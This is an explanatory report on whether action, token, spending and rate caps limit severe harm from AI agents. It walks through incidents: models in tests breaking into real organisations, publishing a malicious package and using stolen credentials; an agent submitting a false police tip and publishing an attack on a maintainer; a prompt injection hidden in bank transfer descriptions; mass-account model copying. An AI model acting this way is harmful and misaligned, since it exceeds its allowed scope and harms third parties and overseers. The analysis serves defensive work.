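### Would a tighter cap have stopped the package?

A single upload published the package, but only after about 1,400 actions. A cap of 1,000 actions would have ended the run before the upload, so the case is also evidence for caps.

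OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and entered the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic then reviewed its own past exercises and found further attacks on real organisations. The table applies the same cap of 1,000 actions to the three runs that Anthropic studied most closely.

| Model | Actions in the run | When the attack or publication began | Effect of a 1,000-action cap |
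|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2,074 | Action 1,816 | Ends the run before the attack |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1,881 | About action 1,400 | Ends the run before publication |
| Internal research model | 1,329 | Action 772 | Ends the run after the attack has begun |

A cap of 700 actions would have prevented all three, though not Mythos 5's earlier attempts to use payment credentials. But Opus 4.7 spent its first 1,807 actions on its assigned target, and the cap would have cut off more than half of that permitted work in an exercise meant to measure what the model could do. The figure of 700 also comes from hindsight. It would not have helped at PocketOS, where a single request caused the harm.

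Mythos 5 took more than 1,300 actions between choosing its plan and carrying it out because it lacked permission to publish, and it spent much of that time getting an account. Once it could publish, real machines installed the package within a few dozen actions. An agent that helps a developer maintain a popular package might already have an account and permission to publish, and could do the same in a handful of commands. The protection from a cap in this case therefore came from the obstacles before the harmful step, and removing them would reduce it.

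The stopping point would also have mattered. If a cap had ended the session at action 1,420, soon after the model published the package, the model couldn't have used the stolen credentials. But the package would have stayed on PyPI and kept collecting credentials from any machine that installed it.

### When the cap takes effect

The software that runs an agent often checks its caps between steps, after it has carried out a request. If a request deletes a database and takes the agent over a cap, the agent stops only after the deletion.

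Software can prevent some overspending by estimating the most a step could cost before running it, and refusing the step if the remaining budget is too small. This does little to stop a deletion, which almost any remaining budget would cover.

A cap that relies on billing data from another system may act later still. If the data arrive $d$ minutes late and the agent takes $r$ actions a minute, it can take about $rd$ actions after passing the cap. With a five-minute delay and six actions a minute, that is 30. Those actions might add a few dollars to a runaway bill, but if the agent has permission to delete live data, any one of them could be harmful. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so a cap with even a ten-second delay would have acted too late.

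One of the runs in Anthropic's September assessment ended because of a token budget. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable by giving it the same network address as another machine. It recognised that the task was now impossible and tried to abort, but a fault in Anthropic's software prevented it. It tried to give up seven more times. It also looked for other machines, broke into one that belonged to an outside organisation, harvested more credentials, changed the system's settings and read one person's private information before the budget ran out. Because the agent had been unable to stop the run itself, the run might have gone on longer without the cap, but the cap did not prevent the break-in.

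A cap can also cause harm by stopping an agent partway through a task. Suppose an agent is replacing the password that a company's programs use to reach a database. It creates the new password, cancels the old one and then updates each program. If its budget runs out after the second step, every program loses access to the database, even though each command was correct. A database can group several changes into a *transaction*, which takes effect completely or not at all, but a transaction usually can't cover changes across several separate services. Bhardwaj and colleagues reserve time for a handover note that tells someone how to finish the job, but the programs still can't reach the database until that person acts.

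The internal research model's attack began after the exercise shut down the target machine at a preset 24-hour limit but left the model running. The model went looking for the missing target and reached the public internet. It spent roughly 50,000 tokens considering whether what it had found was real, and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. According to Anthropic's July account, the model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's systems. It stopped when it recognised that the company was real.

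Anthropic later replayed the run from the point where the model discovered its target was gone. This time the instructions included a command for ending an impossible task without penalty. In every replay, the model abandoned the task within four turns.

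## When can one message or answer cause serious harm?

The damage from a message depends on who gets it, whether they believe it, and what they do before a correction arrives. Unlike a database, which deletes a table as soon as it receives a valid command from an authorised account, a person can doubt a message, check it or ignore it.

Suppose an agent sends out a false warning that the tap water is unsafe. If the warning reaches $m$ households, a share $q$ of them act on it before the correction, and acting costs each of those households $\ell$, the loss is

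$$L = m\,q\,\ell$$

If the agent emails a warning to ten neighbours and a fifth of them buy $10 of bottled water, the loss is $20. If it sends the same warning through the water company's alert system to 100,000 households and a fifth of them do the same, the loss is $200,000. The agent uses the same number of tokens to write the warning in both cases. A message to one recipient can also cause serious harm if that person can arrest someone or evacuate a building, because $\ell$ is then very large even though $m$ is one.

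### The Philadelphia tip

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company's account. The instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't forbid submitting forms.

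One of the pages had a form for tips about a murder. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area" around a street named on the page, although the website gave no description of the killer. The model also wrote a request for the police to contact it, but left the name and contact fields empty.

The police website flagged the tip as spam, and it never reached the centre where the department vets tips, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Bonifacic (2026) notes in *An Anthropic model submitted a false homicide tip to Philadelphia police* that the tip doesn't seem to have diverted any police resources. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic places the tip among several kinds of unintended behaviour that had minimal real-world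 impact, and rates them all as much less severe than the break-ins described earlier.

A more credible tip, with a working phone number and the name of a real person, might have passed the filter, and detectives might then have questioned that person or neglected a better lead. Any correction would have come very late, because Anthropic did not discover the tip until 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The police knew nothing about it until Anthropic contacted them in October, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026).

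The message was about 40 tokens long, so no workable spending cap would have stopped it, and neither would a limit of one form a day. A rate limit could have reduced the number of other forms the model sent during the same test. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the company's report doesn't give the number of incidents or the share of runs in which they occurred, so nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much this reduction would have mattered.

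### The post about a software maintainer

In February 2026 an AI agent apparently wrote and published a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who had rejected its code. Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. According to *12th February 2026* (Willison, 2026), a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun offered a small performance improvement for a task labelled as a good first issue for newcomers. Shambaugh closed the contribution, and the account replied with a link to the post.

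The account belonged to "MJ Rathbun", which Mossdorf's *WTF* describes as the persona of an AI agent. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run agents on their own computers. The post complained that Shambaugh had "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors" and accused him of gatekeeping. Shambaugh calls it an attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code, in the summary reproduced in AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026).

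It is uncertain how much of this the agent did by itself. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* calls MJ Rathbun an "alleged" agent and notes that people had recently passed off their own posts as AI behaviour on Moltbook, a social network for agents. Someone who later contacted Shambaugh anonymously and claimed to run the agent denied ordering the post.

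The harm to Shambaugh was limited. Other maintainers could read the original exchange on GitHub, and he could reply on his own blog. The complaint was also about a decision he had made openly. Even so, he later estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he had seen sided with the agent.

The same agent could have done far more damage by accusing someone of a crime and inventing the evidence, especially if the target had no audience and an employer found the post in a search. Professional writers don't always check facts either. Ars Technica, a technology news site, had to withdraw an article about the dispute because it attributed AI-fabricated quotations to Shambaugh.

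Neither the Philadelphia police nor Shambaugh had chosen to use the agent that wrote to or about them. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines 695 reported incidents involving AI agents. Those in which the agent worked with little supervision included harm to people who had never used it and actions that nobody could undo. The incidents came from public databases of AI failures, so the study can't show how common such harm is. It does suggest a problem with relying on users to notice a bad message, since the user may not see the message and the victim may not know that an agent sent it.

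### Two false alarms

In both AI cases, the message came through a channel with little credibility, an anonymous form in one and a new blog in the other. Two older cases that did not involve AI show how much more a message can do when people have good reason to trust its source.

On 23 April 2013 hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The account had almost two million followers, and the bombing of the Boston Marathon eight days earlier made another attack easy to believe. Reuters calculated that the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, lost $136.5 billion in value in just over three minutes. The Associated Press and the White House quickly denied the story, and share prices recovered within minutes.

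The $136.5 billion was a temporary fall in the market value of shares, so it greatly overstates the final loss. Investors who kept their shares lost nothing once prices recovered, while those who sold at the bottom lost money to the people who bought from them. But the speed matters, because some trading programs respond to a headline much as they would to a command, selling before any person has checked it.

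At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed a warning that a ballistic missile was on its way and that this was not a drill. An employee of the state's emergency agency had mistaken an exercise for a real attack and sent the alert. The Federal Communications Commission, the US communications regulator, found that the agency's software let one person send an alert to the whole state without a colleague's approval.

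After 13 minutes, the agency posted on social media that there was no threat, but it took 38 minutes to send a correction to the phones that had received the warning. It had no correction prepared. In the meantime, people hid in bathtubs and said goodbye to their families. One man who had a heart attack that morning later sued the state, blaming the alert. The agency now requires two people to approve an alert and has a correction written in advance.

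A limit of one message a day would have allowed both false alarms. It could even have made them worse, because a correction would also count toward the limit. An agent that had sent the Hawaii alert could not have corrected it until the next day. An operator who rate-limits an agent that can alert the public should exempt corrections or give a person another way to send them.

These cases suggest that when an operator decides what an agent may send, the danger of each message depends partly on whether someone reviews it first and whose name it carries. An agent that drafts a thousand posts for an editor to review can do less harm with any one of them than an agent that can publish a single post under a news agency's name. Mass persuasion and fraud are different because they usually depend on many messages.

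### Secrets and dangerous information

A true message can also cause harm if it discloses something to the wrong person. Sending a correction doesn't help, because the recipient can keep a copy of the original.

In February 2022 an official at Britain's Ministry of Defence emailed a spreadsheet to someone outside the government. He believed it contained about 150 rows, but it had details of nearly 19,000 Afghans who had applied to move to Britain, many of whom had worked with British forces and feared reprisals from the Taliban. The ministry learned of the leak in August 2023, after part of the data appeared on Facebook, and secretly set up a scheme to relocate people at risk. When the government made the leak public in July 2025, it expected the scheme to cost about £850 million.

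An agent with access to such a file and an email account could make the same mistake in one action. It can attach the file by name without reading it, using few tokens, so a token budget wouldn't reliably indicate how much information it could send.

A leak's severity depends on what the recipient can do with it. A review commissioned by the British government concluded in 2025 that appearing in the spreadsheet was unlikely, by itself, to make someone a target, partly because the Taliban already had other sources of information. But some secrets can be acted on with almost no other resources. For example, a violent former partner who learns a woman's new address needs only a way to get there.

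If an agent reveals a password, the harm depends on whether the owner changes it before someone uses it. In the test described earlier, Claude Mythos 5 used stolen credentials within about 160 actions of publishing its package, so the owner may have little time. Other leaks are harder to limit because nobody can change a medical history or the identity of a police informant.

Someone who receives dangerous technical information, such as knowledge relevant to making a weapon, usually needs much more to cause harm. An explanation doesn't supply materials, equipment or practical skill, and attempts often fail for reasons that no document mentions. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists, large sums of money and several years, but its attempts at biological weapons failed. It made a nerve agent and killed more than a dozen people with it on the Tokyo subway in 1995, but the attack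 was far less deadly than the cult had intended.

Causing harm with technical information takes a lot of resources, but a token budget limits only the agent's resources, not the recipient's equipment or skill. One short answer would do little for a beginner who lacks everything else, but it might do a great deal for an experienced group that lacked only that answer. The answer takes the same number of tokens in both cases, so its severity depends on what the recipient already has, which the model provider often doesn't know.

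An AI system may also reduce the skill the recipient needs by helping to plan the work and correct mistakes as they arise, which takes many exchanges. When Anthropic strengthened its safeguards against weapons of mass destruction in May 2025, it said they were meant to prevent extended help with the whole process, not to block single, commonly available facts. A cap could interrupt extended help, though a determined user might open a second account or save the remaining questions for the next day.

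### Long conversations

The strongest evidence that limits on use could reduce severe harm from messages comes from people who talk to chatbots for months. In these cases, the harm may build up over hundreds of replies, even if each would do little damage alone, and it can end in a person's death.

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI in California. They allege that he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to confide in it, sending as many as 650 messages a day. According to their complaint, OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, and the number flagged rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. In a filing that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death and said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

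A court has to decide who is right about the cause. But on the day the family sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training could degrade as a conversation grew. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentioned suicide, but after many messages give an answer that went against the safeguards.

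The earlier calculations assumed that every action carried the same risk. If the risk rises during a conversation, a limit on its length does more than reduce the number of replies. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of a harmful reply grows in proportion to the number of replies so far, so that reply $t$ has a chance $at$. The expected number of harmful replies in a conversation of $n$ replies is

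$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} at = \frac{a\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

If $a$ is 1 in 100,000, a conversation of 200 replies has an expected 0.20 harmful ones. Stopping at 100 replies halves the use and lowers the expected number to 0.05, a quarter as many. If the user then starts a new conversation for another 100 replies, the total is still only 0.10. This reduction disappears if the chatbot remembers the first conversation and continues from it, as many now can.

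Anthropic's test results are consistent with models performing worse in longer conversations. In December 2025 it reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, but in only 86% of test conversations with several turns. The longer tests may have been harder in other ways, so length may not explain the whole gap. An older model, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 56% on the longer tests, so Anthropic achieved a large improvement between models without shortening the conversations.

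Companies have mostly chosen reminders over firm limits. OpenAI added prompts to take a break during long sessions in August 2025. Since January 2026, a California law has required companion chatbot companies to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. A reminder is weaker than a cap because users can dismiss it, and those most at risk may be the least willing to stop.

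Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters, faced lawsuits from several families, including that of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations with one of its chatbots. In October 2025, the company limited users under 18 to two hours of open-ended chat a day. It said it would reduce the limit over the following weeks and planned to end such chat for them by 25 November. The company used the cap to phase out open-ended chat for teenagers rather than as a lasting safeguard.

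A session limit would suit these cases better than it suits a coding agent. Few people need 650 messages a day from a companion, so the limit could be well below the heaviest use and still leave room for ordinary conversation. But a single reply within the limit could still be unsafe. The Raine complaint also alleges that ChatGPT offered to draft a suicide note, which takes only one reply. The limit could also end a session just after someone had described a plan to die, when they might have nobody else to talk to that night. A company that sets such a limit needs an exception for that situation, with a way to reach a person.

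## Which harms need enough resources for caps to matter?

A cap can prevent a harm without getting in the way of an agent's work only if the harm takes more of some resource than the work does. Let $w$ be the amount the work needs, $\theta$ the least amount that could cause the harm, and $B$ the cap. The operator needs a value of $B$ such that

$$w \le B < \theta$$

No token budget can block a deletion command and still allow ordinary work, because the command takes far fewer tokens than the work does. Breaking a large encryption key, however, can take thousands of years of processor time. A cap can be set far below that and still leave enough for ordinary work, even though resource use varies widely from one run to another.

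Three questions help an operator find out whether the gap exists and whether a particular cap falls inside it:

1. Which resource is the bottleneck? This is whatever the harm needs that is hardest to get. For deleting a database it is permission, not tokens.
2. Whose budget pays for it? A cap restricts only the accounts or machines it covers. The quota of someone who publishes a malicious package, for example, doesn't cover the machines that install it.
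3. Does the harm add up steadily, or does it appear only past a threshold? If every stolen record does similar damage, halving the number of records halves the harm. A website that can handle 1,000 requests a second may work normally at 900 and fail at 1,100.

The table applies these questions to eleven harms. "Strongly" means a workable cap could prevent most of the harm. "Partly" means a cap would reduce the harm, but someone could still get around the cap or the worst single event would still be possible. "Hardly" means no workable cap would make much difference.

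| Harm | Bottleneck | Who pays | How the harm grows | Effect of a cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factoring a large encryption key | Processor time | Owner of the processors | None until the job is finished | Strongly |
| Training a new large model | Processor time | Owner of the processors | Little until the model works well | Strongly |
| Running many copies of a model | Processors and memory | Owner of the processors | Steadily, with each copy | Strongly |
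| Flooding a service with traffic | Requests per second | Sender, or owners of hijacked machines | Sharply, past the service's capacity | Strongly, if it covers all senders |
| Running up a bill | Money | Account holder | Steadily, with each dollar | Strongly |
| Breaking into many organisations | Attackers' time, or requests to a model | Attacker, often through several accounts | By one victim at a time | Partly |
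| Copying a model by querying it | Number of answers | Copier, through many accounts | Steadily, then more slowly | Partly |
| Finding an unknown flaw in software | Tokens | Whoever searches | None until a run succeeds | Partly |
| Using a known flaw | A machine without the fix | Attacker, for a few requests | At once, for each machine | Hardly |
| Deleting a live database | Permission | Agent's operator, about a cent | At once | Hardly |
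| Hijacking a bank's assistant | A way to put text in front of it | Attacker, a few cents | At once, for each customer | Hardly |

The last row comes from a security test of a European bank's AI assistant, described in The Context's *Three agent mishaps, one root cause*. The testers sent a customer a few cents and put instructions in the transfer's description. When the customer asked to see recent transactions, the assistant read and followed the instructions, which made it a convincing source of fraudulent messages inside the bank's own app. The attacker didn't need access to the assistant's budget, because the attack started when the customer asked a question that the assistant was there to answer.

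### Processor time

RSA is a widely used method of encryption. Each public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who finds the two primes can read messages encrypted with that key or forge its owner's signature. The fastest known way for an ordinary computer to find them is the general number field sieve, whose running time for a number $N$ grows roughly as

$$\exp\left[\left(\tfrac{64}{9}\right)^{1/3}(\ln N)^{1/3}(\ln\ln N)^{2/3}\right]$$

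In 2020 a team factored RSA-250, an 829-bit challenge number, using about 2,700 core-years, which is the work one processor core would do in 2,700 years. A coding agent running nonstop on a 16-core machine would use 1.3 core-years a month, so it would need about 2,000 months to repeat the result. Its operator could allow it ten times as much computation and still be safe from this particular harm.

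Two people set factoring records in September 2026. Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored the 862-bit number RSA-260 with help from graphics processors and AI agents (kjfriedo, *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*). One of the researchers who set the 2020 record had expected RSA-260 to take about three times as much computation as RSA-250 (Hall, *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?*). Sixteen days after Lu, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with Claude (Weis, 2026, *RSA-896*).

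Ivezic (2026) reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that Weis ran the job on idle GPUs. The bottleneck matters here because a token budget would have restricted Claude's work on the software but not the GPU time used for the factoring. A quota on GPU time would have restricted the factoring directly, provided the quota also covered idle machines. Many organisations let staff use spare capacity freely because it costs them little, so a job that can wait for spare capacity could grow very large.

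The formula also shows which keys a cap can protect. A 1,024-bit key, which some older systems still use, should take about 30 times as much work to break as RSA-896. That is far beyond an ordinary allowance but within reach of a company with a large data centre, so a quota could stop someone inside that company from doing it. *Is RSA broken?*, a website that tracks factoring records, estimates that a 2,048-bit key, the usual modern length, is about 35 billion times harder to break than RSA-896. No quota is needed to stop an agent from breaking a key of that length with known methods. Both figures are rough because the formula leaves out smaller terms.

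Training a large model from scratch is similar. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the main training of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.788 million GPU-hours, or about $5.6 million at $2 an hour, not counting earlier research. One GPU would need 318 years to do the same work. An agent given a few GPUs for its ordinary work can't train a model comparable to V3 on them, even if it has the code and data and nobody is watching.

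Modifying an existing model is much cheaper. In 2023 Pranav Gade, Simon Lermen and colleagues spent less than $200 to remove the safety training from a version of Llama 2, a model that Meta had made available for anyone to download. A compute quota worth $1,000 would rule out training V3 but pay for that modification at least five times. If the harm an operator fears is a model that helps with dangerous requests, $\theta$ is the price of the cheapest way to get one, and this way cost less than $200.

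Running copies of a model takes memory as well as processor time. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers it learned in training. At one byte each, they take up 671 gigabytes, which would fill most of the memory on five Nvidia H200 processors. Companies usually buy these processors in servers of eight. An agent that tried to run a hundred copies of itself, each on its own server, would need 800 processors. With a quota of 16, it could run only two copies.

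However, one server can run many agents at once, so an operator who wants to limit how much work the copies do should also cap tokens per second. If an agent copies the model to machines outside the company, the company's quota no longer applies, and whoever owns those machines pays for the computation. The transfer takes few tokens, though it needs a network connection and permission to read the file.

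### When the bill is the harm

In May 2026 an AI agent asked to join DN42, a network on which hobbyists practise running internet infrastructure. It said its user wanted an index of the network by the following week, when the agent's key to AWS, Amazon's cloud service, would expire. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) reproduces the request and the exchanges that followed. Other participants soon worried that the agent would probe every machine on the network.

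According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026), the agent decided that the job needed five servers with 48 processors each, along with other equipment. It then ran the setup instructions several times, duplicating everything. The user noticed about a day later, when AWS charged $6,531.30. AWS eventually reduced the bill to $1,894. Community members estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job.

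Some of the story is uncertain. According to the Context, Lan Tian later conceded that "bankrupted" was an exaggeration, and some readers suspect an impostor wrote some of the later comments attributed to the user. The number and type of servers come from the agent's own description of its plans.

The charge was for computers the agent rented, so a cap on its model tokens would not have counted it. A payment limit on the AWS account would have, but it also needed to take effect quickly. A bill of $6,531 in 24 hours is about $272 an hour, and at that rate the agent would have passed a $100 limit in about 22 minutes. AWS's budget tool relies on billing data that can lag by up to 24 hours, so the agent could have run up the entire bill before the tool detected it.

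Tobias Schmidt, an AWS consultant quoted by InfoQ, recommends blocking expensive types of server in advance, because AWS can then refuse an agent's request for one immediately. Schmidt also described a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month and received a bill for $14,000 in a single day. Attackers had stolen its access keys and used them to run Claude. A cap on the attackers' own accounts would not have helped, because the charges went to the agency's account. A fast hard limit on the agency's account would have worked very well, since the agency normally spent about a thousandth of what it lost.

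A delay in enforcing a spending cap matters less when money is spent slowly. Amazon spent $1.8 million on a job for Claude that failed and ran 860% over budget, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon's $1.8m Claude blunder shows AI's runaway costs*. That implies a budget of about $190,000. The job was to match author information with product listings, and nobody noticed the overrun for five months, according to TechSpot's *Amazon spent $1.8 million on a failed AI project* (2026). Even a cap that took effect a day late would probably have saved Amazon most of the $1.6 million it spent over budget.

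### Many requests from many accounts

Some harms grow with the number of requests, but the spending behind them doesn't fall on a single bill that a cap could limit. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its coding agent, to attack about thirty organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign. At the peak the AI made thousands of requests, often several a second, a rate no human team could have matched.

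Only a very tight cap would have interfered. Even if every one of those requests had been a call to the model, today's lowest standard rate limit for Opus 5.5, about 66 requests a second, would have allowed them. Software companies that run several coding agents at once need similar capacity.

A tighter cap would reduce the number of victims, but an attacker who has to drop some targets will keep the most valuable ones. Suppose, for illustration, that the second most valuable of thirty targets is worth half as much to the attacker as the first, the third a third as much, and so on. Halving the list to fifteen then removes only 17% of the total value.

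The group could also spread its work over more accounts. With $k$ accounts and a cap of $B$ on each, the total available is $kB$, so the condition for preventing a harm becomes $kB < \theta$. The operator of an ordinary agent knows $k$, but a model provider selling to the public often doesn't, because one customer can pose as thousands.

Copying a model shows how large $k$ can be. The copier collects the model's answers to many questions and trains another model to imitate them, a technique called *distillation*. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek.

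The 24,000 accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which a keen ordinary user could reach within a month. To hold them to a million exchanges in total, Anthropic would have had to cap each account at 41. A cap that low would drive away honest customers, and the copiers could respond by opening more accounts.

The price wouldn't have stopped them either. If each exchange produced 1,000 tokens of output at the Opus 5.5 price used earlier, 16 million exchanges would cost $320,000 before input, a small sum for a company that trains large models. A useful copy may also need far fewer exchanges. Anthropic attributed 150,000 to DeepSeek, less than 1% of the total, and still thought them worth reporting, partly because they targeted the model's reasoning.

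A limit on the combined total across many accounts would fit this harm better. To enforce one, the provider has to work out which accounts belong together, for example from shared payment details or near-identical questions. It will sometimes group unrelated accounts, since students at one university may share an internet address and ask the same homework questions. It will also miss some accounts that belong together. Anthropic said that one reseller's network had tried to hide copying by mixing it with ordinary customers' requests.

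Sometimes the scarce resource belongs to the victim. The Context describes an agent using the account of a contributor to Fedora, a version of Linux. The agent reassigned bug reports, wrote plausible replies and argued with the volunteers who maintain the software until they accepted an off-topic change. The change went out in a release of Fedora's installer before the maintainers reversed it. The account's owner said that someone had stolen the login details.

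The agent needed few resources to write changes, but the maintainers had to read them. If a review takes half an hour, an agent that submits twenty changes a day uses ten hours of their time, and a limit of two a day reduces that to one hour. The limit would protect the maintainers' time and let them spend longer on each change, but either of the two changes could still be bad.

### Finding a flaw and using it

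Finding a flaw in software often takes far more resources than using it in an attack. An attacker may have to look in thousands of places, but once they know where a flaw is and how to exploit it, attacking a machine can take only a few messages.

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report running the model about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, to look for vulnerabilities. The model found a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker crash a machine remotely, along with several dozen other problems. The whole search cost less than $20,000. The run that found the old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

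A $50 cap on each run would therefore have prevented nothing, even though the $20,000 total is substantial. The cap has to apply to the whole search. Suppose each run costs $20 and has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a particular flaw. A total budget of $20,000 gives a 63% chance of finding it, and $5,000 gives 22%.

Searches of this kind are also easy to split. Carlini and colleagues asked each agent to concentrate on a different file, so that many could work at once without repeatedly finding the same bug. Twenty people with $1,000 accounts could divide up the files and find almost as many bugs as one person with $20,000. Factoring a number is harder to divide among strangers, because its final stages need machines that exchange a lot of data.

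The same team's attack on FreeBSD, a related operating system, shows most clearly how much more work it can take to find a flaw than to exploit it. The model spent several hours scanning hundreds of files, found a 17-year-old flaw and wrote an attack that gave full control of a server running a common file-sharing service. The finished attack takes six requests. Under a cap of 600 requests a day, someone could still attack 100 servers a day, starting with the most important one.

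A search budget matters even less once a flaw is public. A published fix helps attackers work out what was wrong, and many machines go without the fix for months. Carlini and colleagues gave the model a list of known flaws in Linux. In half a day, and for less than $1,000, the model turned one of them into a working attack that let an ordinary user of a machine take full control of it. If someone then shares the attack, others can use it without spending that time or money.

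The split between finding an attack and using it is slightly different in cryptography. HAWK was a candidate for an American standard for quantum-resistant digital signatures. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview and one researcher found a better attack on it after 60 hours and about $100,000 of model use. Experts had examined HAWK for two years without finding the weakness.

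For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work of recovering a secret key fell from $2^{64}$ steps to $2^{38}$, a factor of about 67 million. At a billion steps a second, recovery would take less than five minutes instead of 585 years. Real steps take longer, and *Some notes about Anthropic's new results*, a cryptographer's blog post, reports that the attack takes a few hours on a weakened version that HAWK's designers had provided as a challenge. A compute quota that would have protected such a key before the attack was discovered would be far too high afterwards.

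Larger HAWK keys remain impractical to attack because of the computation required. Nobody was at risk in practice, because HAWK was not in use, and its designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic published the result. The result is also a reason not to cap such searches too tightly. Some of the people looking for flaws wanted to fix them, and the $100,000 spent on the search kept others from adopting a standard that was weaker than they believed.

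The cost of a search doesn't indicate how practical its result will be. Anthropic spent another $100,000 or so, and a billion tokens of output, on an attack against a simplified form of AES, the most widely used method of encrypting data with a shared key. The new attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one. But it builds on work in which an attacker must get the victim to encrypt $2^{105}$ (about $4 \times 10^{31}$) chosen messages, so nobody can carry out the attack.

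At a given price of computation, a cap on an agent can reduce the chance that it finds a flaw. The cap can't undo the discovery once someone has found the flaw, and it doesn't limit searches by people with other accounts or their own hardware. An operator who relies on a search being expensive should assume that this protection ends as soon as any search succeeds.

### Overloaded services and other thresholds

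An outage can be a single harmful event caused by many requests arriving together, each of which would be harmless by itself. Limiting the number of requests therefore limits the severity of the outage, so harms of this kind are an exception to the claim that caps affect only scale.

Suppose a service can handle $\mu$ requests a second and its customers send $\lambda$. In the simplest model of a queue, where requests arrive at random and take varying times to process, the average time to an answer is

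$$\frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}$$

If $\mu$ is 1,000 and $\lambda$ is 700, an answer takes 1/300 of a second, or about 3 milliseconds. An agent that adds 200 requests a second raises this to 10 milliseconds, which nobody would notice. If it adds 400, requests arrive faster than the service can handle them, and the queue grows by 100 every second. After ten minutes, 60,000 requests are waiting, and a new customer waits a minute for an answer. Many customers will give up or try again, and the retries make the queue longer.

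The agent can do serious damage above 300 requests a second but almost none below that. A limit of 200 therefore prevents the outage, and tightening it to 100 would bring little further benefit.

The period a cap covers has to match how quickly the harm can happen. A quota of a million requests a day averages about 12 a second, but an agent could send them all at 400 a second. A service that can handle 300 a second would be overloaded for 42 minutes, then need another 14 minutes to clear the 250,000 requests still waiting. The daily quota is useful because it limits the outage to about an hour, but only a limit per second prevents it.

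The limit also has to apply to the agents' combined traffic. Two agents each sending 200 requests a second bring the total to 1,100, which overloads the service. To prevent that, the agents' rates must add up to less than $\mu - \lambda$, so the service needs an aggregate limit of under 300 requests a second. That limit should be based on the service's busiest hour, when $\lambda$ may be much higher.

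Deliberate attackers usually send traffic from machines that belong to other people. In 2023 the internet company Cloudflare saw an attack that peaked at 201 million requests a second from only about 20,000 machines, or roughly 10,000 a second from each. The attackers opened requests and cancelled them immediately, which took little work for the sending machines but still made the servers process the requests. A spending cap on whoever directed those machines would not have counted this traffic. The service under attack, or a company that filters its traffic, is better placed to enforce a limit because it can count everything that arrives.

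A software flaw can let an attacker bring down a service without flooding it with traffic. The OpenBSD vulnerability that Mythos Preview found would have let an attacker crash a machine with a few specially made messages. A rate limit therefore protects a service only as long as nobody knows how to bring it down with less traffic.

A harm can also require a minimum amount of money or computing power. Some digital currencies keep their records on a *blockchain*, a shared ledger that participants protect by contributing computation. Someone who controls more than half of that computation can rewrite recent payments and spend the same coins twice. In August 2020 an attacker did this to Ethereum Classic. The analysis firm Bitquery estimated that the attacker spent about $192,000 on rented computing power and took about $5.6 million.

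Half the computing power would probably have gained the attacker nothing, because the rest of the network would have extended the true record faster than the attacker could replace it. A spending cap just below what the attack required would then have prevented a loss 29 times larger than the attacker's spending. But the attack required so little because few people were contributing computing power to that currency. The same $192,000 would have made no difference to Bitcoin, whose network was far larger, so a cap that is tight enough for one network may be much too loose for another.

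## Do caps make severe harm less likely?

The best argument for caps is that they make severe events less likely, even though they don't make those events any less bad. An agent with a small budget may use it up before it finishes a difficult attack, or before repeated failure leads it to try something its operator would forbid. A rate limit also slows the agent down, which gives people more time to notice a problem and step in.

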